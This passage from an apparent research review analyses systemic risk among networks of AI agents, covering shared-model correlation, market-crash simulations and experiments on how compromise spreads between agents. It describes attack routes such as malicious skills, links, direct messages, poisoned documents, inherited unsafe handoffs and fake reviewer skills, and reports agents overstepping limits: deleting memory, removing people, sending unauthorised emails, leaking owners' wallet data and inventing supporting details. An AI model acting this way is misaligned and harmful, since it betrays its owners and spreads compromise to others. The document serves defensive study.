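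This supports one of the twelve links, from security to economics, but does not close the loop. He and colleagues assume that an agent's owner chooses the level of defence that minimises cost, so a higher risk of attack would normally lead to more defence. The worked example above behaves differently because the marketplace can spend only what its fees bring in. He and colleagues do argue in words that one malicious instruction can spread through shared memory, use up shared budgets and cause losses far greater than the original failure. However, their equation includes only an expected loss, with no term for how the loss spreads from one agent to the next.

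### What nobody has measured

The network models assume that a node stops working when it leaves the main cluster, which is their hardest assumption to carry over to agents. A server stops without electricity, but a dozen importers and data sellers cut off from the rest of the market could go on trading with one another. No one has measured how small such a group can become before its members are no longer viable, or what share of agents cannot work without a particular partner or service. The calculations also remove agents at random, whereas a flaw in a shared AI model could disable a large group of similar agents at once.

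The trust models lack figures for how quickly trust returns after a breach, how strongly automated buyers panic, and how much one kind of trust depends on another. The worked loop also needs figures for how much transactions fall for a given loss of trust, what share of revenue goes to security, and how many breaches an extra dollar of security spending prevents. Companies may know some of these figures privately, but a single company's accounts would not show how its security affects everyone else's.

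Some of the measurements would be fairly easy to make. A marketplace could give notice, switch off one payment provider for an hour, and count how many agents find another way to pay, how many wait and how many fail. It could then repeat the test without notice to see how many of the backups still work.

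## Models of many agents built on the same AI model

A shared AI model can cause many agents to fail at once. Writers on AI often call a population of such agents a monoculture, after the practice of planting a whole region with one crop variety, which a single blight can destroy.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) develops at length the mathematics of many agents built on the same AI model. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, wrote this preliminary monograph, dated August 2026, in a personal capacity. They claim that when the harm is irreversible, neither adding agents nor monitoring them can remove the risk from a shared model, so only measures taken in advance will work. The claim about adding agents rests on simple arithmetic, but the claim about monitoring depends heavily on what counts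 as prevention.

### Expected harm from one agent

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt that the bank then fails to recover, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee carry this over to agents:

expected harm = probability × severity × reach.

The probability is the chance that the agent takes at least one harmful action in a session. If the chance of a harmful action at each step is h and the agent takes T steps before a human looks, the probability is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm times the share of it that nobody detects in time and repairs. Reach is the number of accounts, records or dollars that the action can affect, including through permissions that the agent doesn't normally use.

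Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives the wrong answer when a common cause, such as an attack, changes all three. In the monograph's main example, an agent takes 12 steps and h is 0.4 per cent, so the probability over all 12 steps is 4.7 per cent. During an attack, h rises to 18 per cent and the probability to 91 per cent. The unrepaired share rises from 15 to 75 per cent, and reach is multiplied by two and a half. By the formula, expected harm rises about 240-fold, although no single factor rises more than twentyfold. Attacks occur in only 3 per cent of the simulated sessions, but these make up 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions.

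Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers to make the mechanism visible. They describe the parameters throughout the monograph as illustrative and ask readers to take the figures as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts".

### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

Suppose that the harm from each of n agents has variance σ², and that the harm from any two of them has correlation ρ. The variance of the total is nσ² for the agents taken singly plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

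σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Nagaraj and Lee use this formula for AI monitors that share a blind spot, but the algebra is the same for agents that share a weakness. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of σ².

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2008 | 0.5005 |

If each agent's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of only 0.2, going from 10 agents to 1,000 reduces the variance of their average error from 0.28σ² to about 0.20σ², which is about the same as for five agents with independent errors.

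Variance treats good and bad surprises alike, so Nagaraj and Lee measure harm by expected shortfall, the average over the worst few per cent of cases. In their example, ordinary mistakes cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per agent, and in 3 per cent of cases a fault in the shared model adds 1 unit for every agent, so the overall average is 0.18. In a very large fleet (their term for a population of agents), ordinary mistakes always average close to 0.15. The worst 5 per cent of cases therefore consist of the 3 per cent with the fault and 2 per cent without it, and the average harm in them is 0.15 + 3/5, or 0.75, which adding agents cannot lower. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

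Adding models can lower the 0.75. By the same method, splitting the fleet evenly between two models whose faults are equally frequent but independent gives about 0.66, and splitting it among ten such models gives about 0.32. Adding only a second supplier is therefore a weak remedy, at least by this measure.

The theorem assumes a fault that hits every user of the model at once, and how often such faults occur has to be measured. A provider that sends each update to 1 per cent of its customers first would catch many bad updates before they became common shocks, but would not remove a weakness that all versions of the model share.

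Attackers gain more from defeating a shared model when more agents depend on it, so Nagaraj and Lee let the chance of an attack grow with the size of the fleet. In their example, the chance is the number of agents divided by 2,000. With one agent, the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of cases is 0.16. With 100 agents or more, all of those cases are attacks and the average rises to 1.15, so under this assumption a larger fleet is more dangerous per agent. The result also requires the cost of an attack to stay the same as the fleet grows. A provider with more customers can also afford a better defence, which would reduce the risk.

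Using different models does not guarantee that agents behave independently either. Suppose each agent's harm increases by a fraction λ of its peers' average harm, as it might if the agent copied their decisions. If average harm is 0.15 when λ is zero, it is 0.15/(1 − λ) in general. If λ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 in a crisis, average harm rises from 0.167 to 0.375 in every crisis, even though the agents share no model. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. That suggests a low λ in calm conditions, but nobody has tested whether it rises in a crisis.

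### Contagion between similar agents

Nagaraj and Lee model contagion using the reproduction number R in a random network. If R is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − exp(−RS). At R = 2, that share is about 80 per cent. Dividing the fleet into eight isolated blocks would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 10 per cent of all agents, but an attacker who starts one in each block would still reach about 80 per cent.

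Agents are connected by shared passwords and software, and by the messages they send one another in ordinary language. In one of the monograph's examples, R is 0.8 through shared software and 0.4 through persuasion. An operator who had audited only the software would consider the fleet safe, but the two values add up to 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the agents. The values can be added only if an agent that was persuaded to take a harmful action can then spread the compromise by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, the overall R is the larger of the two values, 0.8, and the outbreak dies out.

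Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, apply similar reasoning to agents that trade shares. Using published success rates for malicious instructions, they calculate that one compromised agent can start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if the readers run the most resistant AI model tested. The calculation uses a branching process, in which each compromised agent compromises a random number of others, with mean R. If each compromised agent posts one message to ten new readers, R exceeds 1 when the success rate is above 10 per cent. At a success rate of 15 per cent, R is 1.5. The chance s that the outbreak still dies out solves s = (0.85 + 0.15s)¹⁰, which gives about 37 per cent. With 100 readers, a success rate just above 1 per cent would be enough for R to exceed 1, so a larger audience can cancel a large improvement in resistance.

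A shared model changes what such an average means. If ten readers run different models, a success rate of 15 per cent might mean that one or two of them usually fall for a given message. If they all run the same model, it might mean that 15 per cent of messages fool all ten readers and the rest fool none. R is 1.5 in both cases, but when the readers share a model, an attacker who can try many messages needs to find only one that works, after which R is 10. Real agents that share a model probably fall between these two cases, because the same model can respond differently to the same message in different settings.

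### Does only prevention work against irreversible harm?

The monograph's boldest claim is that no amount of detection or repair can make an agent acceptable if it can do irreversible harm on a large enough scale, so that ability has to be removed beforehand. In its example, the worst attack scenario leads to an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 in about 0.59 per cent of sessions. The owner wants the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of sessions to stay below $2,500. Sessions with such a transfer make up about 59 per cent of that worst 1 per cent, so the average loss is at least $50,000 × 0.59, or almost $30,000. In the simulation, where most transfers are larger than the minimum, it is $147,979.

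The proof depends on assumption A3, under which the loss from irreversible actions does not depend on how much the owner spends on review or repair. If spending cannot change the loss, it cannot bring the loss below a limit. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers can block a share q of the dangerous actions, the bound shrinks by the factor 1 − q and review can partly replace prevention. In the chapter's first simulation, reviewers do block harmful actions, stopping nine out of ten that they examine.

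With these numbers, blocking 90 per cent of the transfers would still leave an average loss of about $14,800. The owner would have to block a little over 98 per cent to meet the limit. So the practical advice may still hold for an agent that can move large sums, depending on how good the reviewers are and how much loss the owner accepts.

A later chapter repeats the claim for real-time monitoring. Catastrophes arrive at a rate Λ, and the chance of at least one in a period T is 1 − exp(−ΛT), whatever the monitors do. This assumes that the irreversible step takes no time and that no intervention affects Λ. These assumptions exclude cases where a monitor sees an agent behaving oddly and shuts it down before the irreversible step. For example, a compromised purchasing agent may well read a poisoned file, look up an account and draft a payment before it sends any money.

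Nagaraj and Lee write that monitoring regains some of its power if the step does take time, for instance because payments settle only after a delay, but they classify the delay itself as prevention. They also count compulsory human approval as prevention in their example of medical triage. These labels make the claim much less surprising. If the freight importer's agent has to hold every payment above $1,000 for an hour, stopping a fraud requires both the delay and somebody who notices during that hour that the seller is an impostor.

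The monograph also warns that detection can drive attackers towards undetectable methods. In its example, harm from undetectable methods grows from 0.15 to 0.40 units as spending on detection rises. By the same equations, total harm from detectable and undetectable methods falls from about 1.08 to 0.40. More detection would still make things worse overall if undetectable harm were much worse per unit, for example because it is irreversible, but the example does not show this.

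### Why owners spend too little on prevention

Suppose a safeguard costs an importer $100 a month and saves it $80 in expected losses. It also saves the importer's trading partners $60, because the importer's agent, if compromised, would infect theirs. The safeguard is worth buying for the group, but the importer won't buy it because it would lose $20 a month.

Nagaraj and Lee extend this to a network of firms. Each firm chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, at a cost that rises with the square of the level. A firm choosing for itself sets the level in proportion to the harm it would suffer from a compromise that starts there, including harm that returns through its partners. A planner choosing for everyone would count the harm to all firms along all paths, so the gap between the two levels is largest for the best-connected firms. In their example of 200 firms with about six outgoing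 connections each, the formulas give an average level of about 0.13 when firms choose for themselves and a little over 0.43 under the planner. Imposing the planner's levels cuts expected harm by 39 per cent.

The model shows concretely how governance failure can lead to security failure. Firms underinvest in prevention because they aren't liable for the harm they pass on, not because they are careless or short of money. Talking to one another wouldn't help, since each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only compulsory minimum levels of prevention or cutting the connections would solve the problem, but making firms compensate their partners, or taxing them by the same amount, would in principle have the same effect. In the model, breaches also don't reduce what firms can later spend on prevention, so the link runs in only one direction.

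### Shared models or synchronised rules?

Agents that share a model often also share other influences, such as data feeds and automatic rules for when to buy or sell. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026), Kohli separates these influences in a simulation of automated wealth management. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, picks investments, checks the risk daily and trades at once. Half of the agents hold less stock when prices become more volatile. Some 30 per cent halve their holdings after a loss of 15 per cent. Sales push prices down, and the lower prices feed into the next day's risk checks.

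Kohli, an independent researcher, takes more of the parameters from data than Nagaraj and Lee do. Share prices follow the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. The market shares of AI providers come from figures for September 2026, when one chatbot had 80.5 per cent of worldwide use. Two clients picked at random then use the same provider with probability 0.66. Kohli attributes 40 per cent of the variation in an agent's views to its client's circumstances. Of the rest, 48 per cent is common to all providers' models, an estimate from earlier work on AI traders. The correlation between two agents' views is therefore

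0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

As in the variance formula, the inverse of the correlation gives the number of independent agents equivalent to the whole population. For any large number of clients, this is about 2.0. It would rise to only 3.5 if every client had a different provider, because models from different companies still agree so much.

In Kohli's simulation, concentrating agents on fewer AI providers does not make market crashes worse. Kohli measures the five-day fall in the market that agents cause and that only one five-day period in a hundred exceeds. If agents hold strong views and manage 5 per cent of the market, this fall is 1.44 per cent with a single provider and 2.05 per cent with fully independent views. Agents' views mostly lead them to move money from one company's shares to another's, so a shared view crowds them into the same shares without making them all leave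 the market. The fall does increase with the share of the market that agents manage, from 0.62 per cent when they manage 1 per cent to 1.41 per cent at 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent at 15 per cent.

The automation makes them leave together. Agents that check risk daily and trade immediately cause falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by an adviser with the same views that reviews each client once a month on staggered dates, although the individual estimates are rough. Varying the thresholds, spreading out the trades and pausing agents when too many sell reduce the measure by 63 per cent, while spreading clients over more AI providers changes it by 0.2 per cent.

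Concentration does matter when a single provider fails. Kohli gave the agents false bad news for five days. When the news reached only one provider, the market fell by up to 1.05 per cent if that provider had 80 per cent of clients, by 0.67 per cent if it had 40 per cent, and by 0.19 per cent if it was one of ten equal providers. When the news reached every provider, the market fell by about the same amount whether clients were concentrated (1.22 per cent) or not (1.28 per cent). Diversity therefore protects against a fault in one model but not against false news that reaches all of them.

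Kohli presents these results as a qualification of Nagaraj and Lee, who want limits on shared dependence on any one model. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem concerns a fault that harms every user of a model, and Kohli also finds that concentration magnifies such faults. They disagree only about periods when the shared model is working as intended. A data marketplace might show both effects. Buyers with the same model could all choose the same seller, which is disastrous if that seller is an impostor. If buyers with different models all stop purchasing when refunds pass 5 per cent, trading could stop across the whole market in an afternoon.

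The simulation also contains a feedback loop, since sales lower prices and lower prices trigger sales, but the loop adds little to the falls in price. An index that Kohli built to forecast these falls explains 56 per cent of their variation across simulated markets, with or without its term for feedback. Even in a harsher version of the market, where every agent follows a selling rule, the estimated feedback would enlarge the initial fall by about 6 per cent. Most of the damage comes from many agents responding to the same signal at once.

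Replays of real crises suggest that the agents' effect depends on how fast the market falls. With agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the 2020 crash, in which these shares fell 39.7 per cent, would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper. The slower decline of 2008 would have ended 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and bought back in before the bottom.

The main result comes from the weakest part of the calibration. The figures for chatbot use are not specific to investors, and the shares of agents with each selling rule come from research on older investment strategies, because nobody has counted how many AI agents use each rule. Kohli also assigns the rules independently of the AI provider. If clients ask their chatbot to set the selling thresholds, those who share a model may get similar ones, and concentration would then synchronise the selling after all.

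### Losses that spread without a compromise

Selling of this kind can harm an agent that nobody has attacked. Wang and Saxena fed the decisions of actual language models into a simulated market for a single stock. One set of runs had no attacker but included a crash about as large as the 2010 crash. Adding 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened the crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Every agent worked as its designer intended and none sent messages to another, so a reproduction number that counts compromised agents would have been zero.

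This near-doubling is far more than the feedback in Kohli's simulation would suggest. Wang and Saxena's agents all trade the same stock. In their runs with a fake headline, each agent sells its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrive within one round of decisions. Kohli's agents spread their money over 20 stocks and have a cap on how much they can trade in a day. The difference between the two results may therefore reflect the size and timing of orders more than the AI models.

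An attacker could exploit the same mechanism by making a few compromised agents sell. The price would drop, and uncompromised agents with a selling rule would then sell too, lowering it further. A security failure at one firm could cause an economic failure at others. Isolating the agents' messages and passwords would not prevent this, because the agents would still see the same price. Neither simulation includes security budgets that the agents' owners could cut after losses, so neither can show whether the losses would lead to further compromises.

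## Experiments on how compromise spreads from agent to agent

Branching-process models require an estimate of how likely a compromised agent is to compromise the next one. In 2026 several groups measured this by compromising one real agent and watching the others. The measured probability ranges from almost zero to almost one, depending on the AI model, the route of the attack and whether somebody appears to have already approved the harmful action.

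### A worm among OpenClaw agents

OpenClaw is a free program that runs a personal AI agent with access to its owner's files, commands and messaging apps. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified copies on a private network. They compromised the first agent themselves, then let the agents act without human help. The first agent tried to compromise a second through a web link, a direct message, or a recommendation to install a skill, which is an add-on package of instructions and tools. They tested each combination of these three routes, three kinds of harmful instruction and five AI models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

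A trial succeeded only if the harmful instructions remained in the second agent's settings, ran after a restart and appeared in its later messages to others. This happened in 63 per cent of trials.

| AI model | Web link | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
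| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most dangerous route for every model except Minimax-M2.5. GLM-5 resisted most links and messages, but nine out of ten skills compromised it. Allowing the first agent up to three attempts raised the success rate against Kimi-K2.5 from 22 to 40 per cent.

In 90 further trials, the harmful instructions were always still in place after five restarts, and they ran again after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on the route. Zhang and colleagues also tested how far the compromise would spread along 90 chains of up to five steps. It averaged 4.8 steps through skills, 4.1 through links and 3.0 through direct messages, where each agent reworded the text and gradually lost parts of it.

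Hermes Agent, a separate program that scans skills for malicious code, has the same weakness as OpenClaw. An adapted attack on it succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 91 per cent for the same route and model on OpenClaw. But the test network was quiet, and no humans were reading along. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly and succeed less often per contact. None of the five models tested comes from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and newer models have since surpassed all five.

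### Stopping the damage without stopping the spread

OpenClaw can limit which commands an agent may run. With these limits switched on, the harmful instructions never ran, so the success rate fell to zero. Yet they still entered the settings of 75 per cent of agents, and 70 per cent of agents sent them on. An owner who saw no damage might conclude that an agent had not been compromised while it was compromising others.

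Sandboxing, which confines an agent's tools to a temporary environment and discards any changes when the session ends, worked better. Nothing harmful stayed, ran or spread in any trial, whatever the route or model. The result follows from the design and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Presumably a sandbox also discards changes the owner wants to keep.

Few owners seem to use sandboxing. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had it switched on. Only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. One operator complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and so relaxed the rule, which hints at one reason for lax settings in general. That would be a small case of the link from economics to security, since the operator weakened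 a safeguard to save working time.

### From one contact to a whole population

Zhang and colleagues then use their success rates to calculate, rather than observe, how compromise would spread among 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. In the calculation, each agent is in contact with five others per interaction cycle. At a success rate of 0.84, a compromised agent therefore compromises 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle, and at 0.40 it compromises 5 × 0.40 = 2.0.

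The paper's charts label these figures R₀, but they cover only one cycle, whereas a reproduction number covers the whole time that an agent stays compromised. In the main version of the model, owners clean up 5 per cent of compromised agents per cycle, so a compromise lasts 20 cycles on average. Simple multiplication would give 84 and 40 further agents, as long as there were always new ones to reach. Zhang and colleagues get 32 and 21 because they first convert the per-cycle figures into continuous rates:

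ln(1 + 4.2) / −ln(1 − 0.05) = 1.649 / 0.0513 ≈ 32

ln(1 + 2.0) / −ln(1 − 0.05) = 1.099 / 0.0513 ≈ 21.

In the continuous-time model, newly compromised agents start spreading the attack before the cycle ends. They cause part of each cycle's growth, so the model attributes less of that growth to the agent that started it.

With these numbers, 95 to 97 per cent of agents end up compromised at any one time. If owners clean up half of the compromised agents per cycle, the share is still 37 to 58 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning up cannot prevent a large outbreak. But by their equations, the outbreak dies out once owners clean up more than 67 per cent of compromised agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or 81 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. These rates could be easy or impossible to reach depending on whether a cycle lasts a minute or a week, which Zhang and colleagues do not specify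 in their projection.

The success rates in the projection may be too high, because they allow for three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. If a compromised agent had time for only one attempt per contact, the per-cycle figures would be 3.1 and 1.1. The rates may also be too low, because an agent can pass on an attack that does it no damage. Among Kimi-K2.5 agents, 55 per cent sent the instructions on, which would raise that model's figure from 2.0 to 2.75. With commands restricted, the projection's formula would give zero, but at an onward rate of 70 per cent, five contacts would lead to 3.5 new carriers per cycle.

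The assumption that all agents have five contacts matters even more. Suppose 98 per cent of agents have 3 contacts and the other 2 per cent, the hubs, have 103. The average is still 5, but 41 per cent of all contacts lead to a hub. At a success rate of 0.40, an ordinary agent compromises 1.2 others per cycle and a hub about 41. An agent reached through a random contact compromises about 17 on average, compared with 2 when every agent has five contacts. This requires a hub to hold 103 conversations of up to 24 turns in one cycle, which may be unrealistic. In a network of small, closed teams, the assumption overestimates spread, because many of an agent's contacts would already be compromised.

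Experiments have only begun to test how an agent's number of contacts affects the spread of errors. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), one agent spread a wrong answer to two, four or five others. A third of the exposed agents adopted it in each case, so the number of first-round errors rose in proportion to the number of contacts. The test design largely determined that fraction, because each agent saw a reliability score for its own answer and for the other agent's, and the model always chose the answer with the higher score. All agents in a given network also had the same number of contacts, so the experiment cannot show how a hub would affect the spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) groups its measurements by network shape, which makes them a better starting point for a projection than a single average.

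### Models that resist, and attacks that look like routine work

Some newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one of six coding agents an ideology to spread by message. They counted an agent as converted if its own memory file ended up advocating the ideology. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more easily.

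The spread depended heavily on the shape of the network. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, the ideology usually got no further than that second agent. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

Written warnings did much less against AgentWorm. Even the most specific rule that Zhang and colleagues tried, which told agents not to change their own settings at the request of strangers, reduced the worm's success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. One likely reason is that a request to update settings looks like ordinary work, so it raises less suspicion than a call for AI supremacy. The agents also read the rule and the harmful instructions in the same file and often gave them equal weight.

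Compromise can spread between agents that never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates offices and households in which each person has a private assistant, and only the people pass documents to one another. An assistant that reads a poisoned report can store the report's instructions in memory and put them into the next document it writes. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight steps.

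These results depend on two conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers tuned the attack to each AI model beforehand, and the assistants could send documents to an outside service that the attacker controlled. Blocking such connections removes this way of spreading, and without it the instructions deteriorate with each copy, much as they did in AgentWorm's direct messages.

### Inheriting another agent's unsafe work

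An agent may also do harm because it takes over a job that another agent has already steered in a bad direction. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. One motive for the study was the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents shared information on an unauthorised message board.

The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark has 20 scenarios in areas such as refunds, medical privacy and software releases. Each agent faced every scenario in three versions: a legitimate task, a direct request for a prohibited action, and a record of another agent's work that broke off just before the prohibited action, with the single instruction "Continue". The earlier work came from a model modified to refuse less. A log that the tested agent could not alter counted only the prohibited actions that this agent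 itself carried out.

| AI model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The gap between 0–5 per cent and 40–95 per cent arises partly because the legitimate tasks had no harmful aim. The direct requests are a fairer comparison because they had the same aim, tools and target as the inherited work. Compared with direct requests, inheriting the work raised the rate of harm by 5 to 45 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm only after inheriting the work in nine scenarios, and there were no scenarios in which it did harm only when asked directly. For Qwen3.8-27B the corresponding counts were two and one, which is no evidence of an effect.

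Wu and colleagues ran each version only once per scenario. They point out that finding no harm in 20 legitimate tasks is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to 13.9 per cent, which would be alarming in a large network.

Wu and colleagues also tested what agents do when the record they inherit is cut off a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm in these cases, but it also completed none of the tasks safely, and either ran out of time or left the matter unresolved. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened record still contained a complete proposed action, and in none of the other 38. Agents may therefore be swayed more by an inherited action that is ready to carry out than by long reasoning in its favour, although Wu and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

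They state that their results do not "demonstrate an autonomous cascade". The experiment covers a single handoff. With an adoption rate of 40 per cent, R would exceed 1 if each affected agent handed its work to more than 2.5 others on average and every agent that did harm also passed the unsafe plan on. Nobody measured how many agents each one hands work to, or how often an agent that does harm also passes the plan on. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments in a public evaluation tool could exchange data, but the researchers set up that exchange themselves.

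### When one component vouches for another

Agents increasingly combine skills by different makers, and reviewers usually check each skill separately. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills that pass such a check can still do harm together. In one experiment, an agent had to decide whether to install harmful software, either without any review or after a skill that looked like a security reviewer had approved it. Each of five AI models made 401 decisions in each condition.

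On average, the agents installed the software in 1.1 per cent of cases without the approval and 83.9 per cent with it. Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 never installed it without the approval and always did with it. Claude Opus 4.6 also never installed it without the approval, but did so in only 25 per cent of cases with it, so the effect isn't inevitable. Some deference to a security review is sensible, but agents fail when they treat a reassuring report as proof that a later action is legitimate.

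Milder signals had smaller effects. In another test, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests. They approved 15.7 per cent when the preceding text was unrelated, 27.0 per cent when it described a related task, and 34.0 per cent when a skill had given favourable advice that was explicitly not an authorisation. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47 to 88 per cent, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly.

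A third test involved no approval. One skill could find a target, such as a device or a user account, and another could change it. With only one of the two skills, agents did harm in at most 1.4 per cent of cases on average. With both, the average was 33.6 per cent, ranging from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4. Failures between components can therefore occur without a failure of trust, when one component supplies what the other lacks.

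These experiments were all run inside single agents in a mock environment. The approval experiment is still relevant to agent networks because a marketplace seller could supply the reviewing skill as easily as the harmful one.

### Live agents with owners and accounts

Two studies let people attack agents that had been running for some time and had email accounts, memories and acquaintances. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents that ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The resulting case studies show what can happen but not how often, especially as the researchers did not record every failed attempt.

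In the clearest case of harm passing between agents, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" that the researcher could later edit. After some edits, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the constitution, unprompted, with another agent, Jarvis. This gave the researcher a way to influence Jarvis, but Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis followed it.

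Agents also passed on caution. An agent named Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another named Mira complied. When the two discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying. In a separate test, an agent refused to publish a malicious announcement to other agents, even though the researcher disguised it in several ways. A reproduction number estimated only from successful attacks would not account for such resistance.

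Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a larger network, an internal platform where more than 100 agents posted in forums, traded goods and rated one another. One malicious message reached all six agents in a test group. Each agent gave away private data from its owner's wallet and forwarded the message to another agent it chose. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and caused over 100 calls to AI models, which the victims' owners had to pay for. It stopped only when the agents reached their activity limits.

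Reputation offered little protection. A false accusation posted by an agent the attacker had manipulated drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented supporting details. In another attack, three fake accounts with official-sounding names each told agents that the other two could confirm their story. Many agents checked with those accounts and then disclosed private information. Microsoft Research also saw a small fraction of agents adopt defensive habits that limited how far attacks spread.

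### Identity and security, but not revenue or institutions

These experiments most strongly support the link from identity to security. An agent that misjudges who is speaking, or what somebody has authorised, is more likely to do harm. Xie and colleagues come closest to the comparison a causal claim needs, because their two conditions differed mainly in the approval. Shapira and colleagues observed a similar contrast on a very small scale. When a researcher copied the name of Ash's owner in a channel where Ash could see that the account number was wrong, Ash refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the same name and deleted its own memory files. The fake accounts on Microsoft's platform fit the pattern, but there was no trial with a single account to show how much the false confirmation added.

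There is less evidence for the reverse link, from security to identity. After taking over Ash, the impostor also renamed the agent and reassigned administrative access to it. The case therefore runs from a false identity to a takeover to a second false identity, but it ends before the renamed agent could deceive others and complete a loop.

The AgentWorm experiment measures how a security failure spreads from agent to agent. Each compromised agent misleads the next under its own name, but this does not make it such a loop, because the takeover and the misleading name are the same event. Checking the sender's identity might not have helped, because the sender really was the agent it appeared to be.

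The experiments provide little economic data beyond the cost of those 100 model calls. That cost is a small link from security to economics, and the experiment did not test how the owners would react to it. None of the studies tracked whether customers left or owners cut their security budgets after an attack. The researchers also set the rules in advance, so no operator had to decide whether to compensate victims, tighten access or close the market.

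Zhang and colleagues reset the entire environment before each trial so that one result could not influence the next. This makes their success rates easier to trust, but it also removes any effect one breach might have had on the chance of another.

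## Experiments in simulated markets run by AI agents

Simulated markets keep accounts and run for longer than the contagion experiments, which ended before any participant could go out of business. Language models play the buyers, sellers, depositors or townspeople, while an ordinary program handles the money. The markets that researchers built in 2026 failed often, usually without an attacker. They provide less evidence about whether one kind of failure leads to another, because most of them leave out the decisions that would connect the two.

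### Bankruptcy without an attacker

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes two simulated markets built at Princeton University. In the first, called The Crash, five firms sell an identical product for 365 days. A language model runs each firm, setting its price every day and deciding how much stock to buy at $1 per unit. About 30 customers arrive per day. Each compares the prices of one, three or five firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm starts with $500, pays $2 a day in overheads and leaves the market for good when its cash falls below zero.

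Karten and colleagues ran each version three times, so each bankruptcy rate is based on 15 firms. When customers compared three prices, 87 per cent of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67 per cent of those on GPT-5.4 and none of those on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most of them failed, and the survivor then charged more than three times the product's cost. The Claude firms settled on prices a little under twice the cost.

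An instruction never to sell below cost helped only sometimes. When all five Gemini firms had it, the bankruptcy rate fell from 87 to 7 per cent. When only three of the five firms had it, more than 80 per cent still went bankrupt in both the Gemini and the GPT-5.4 markets. For GPT-5.4, that was worse than with no instruction. When customers compared all five prices, more than 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the instruction.

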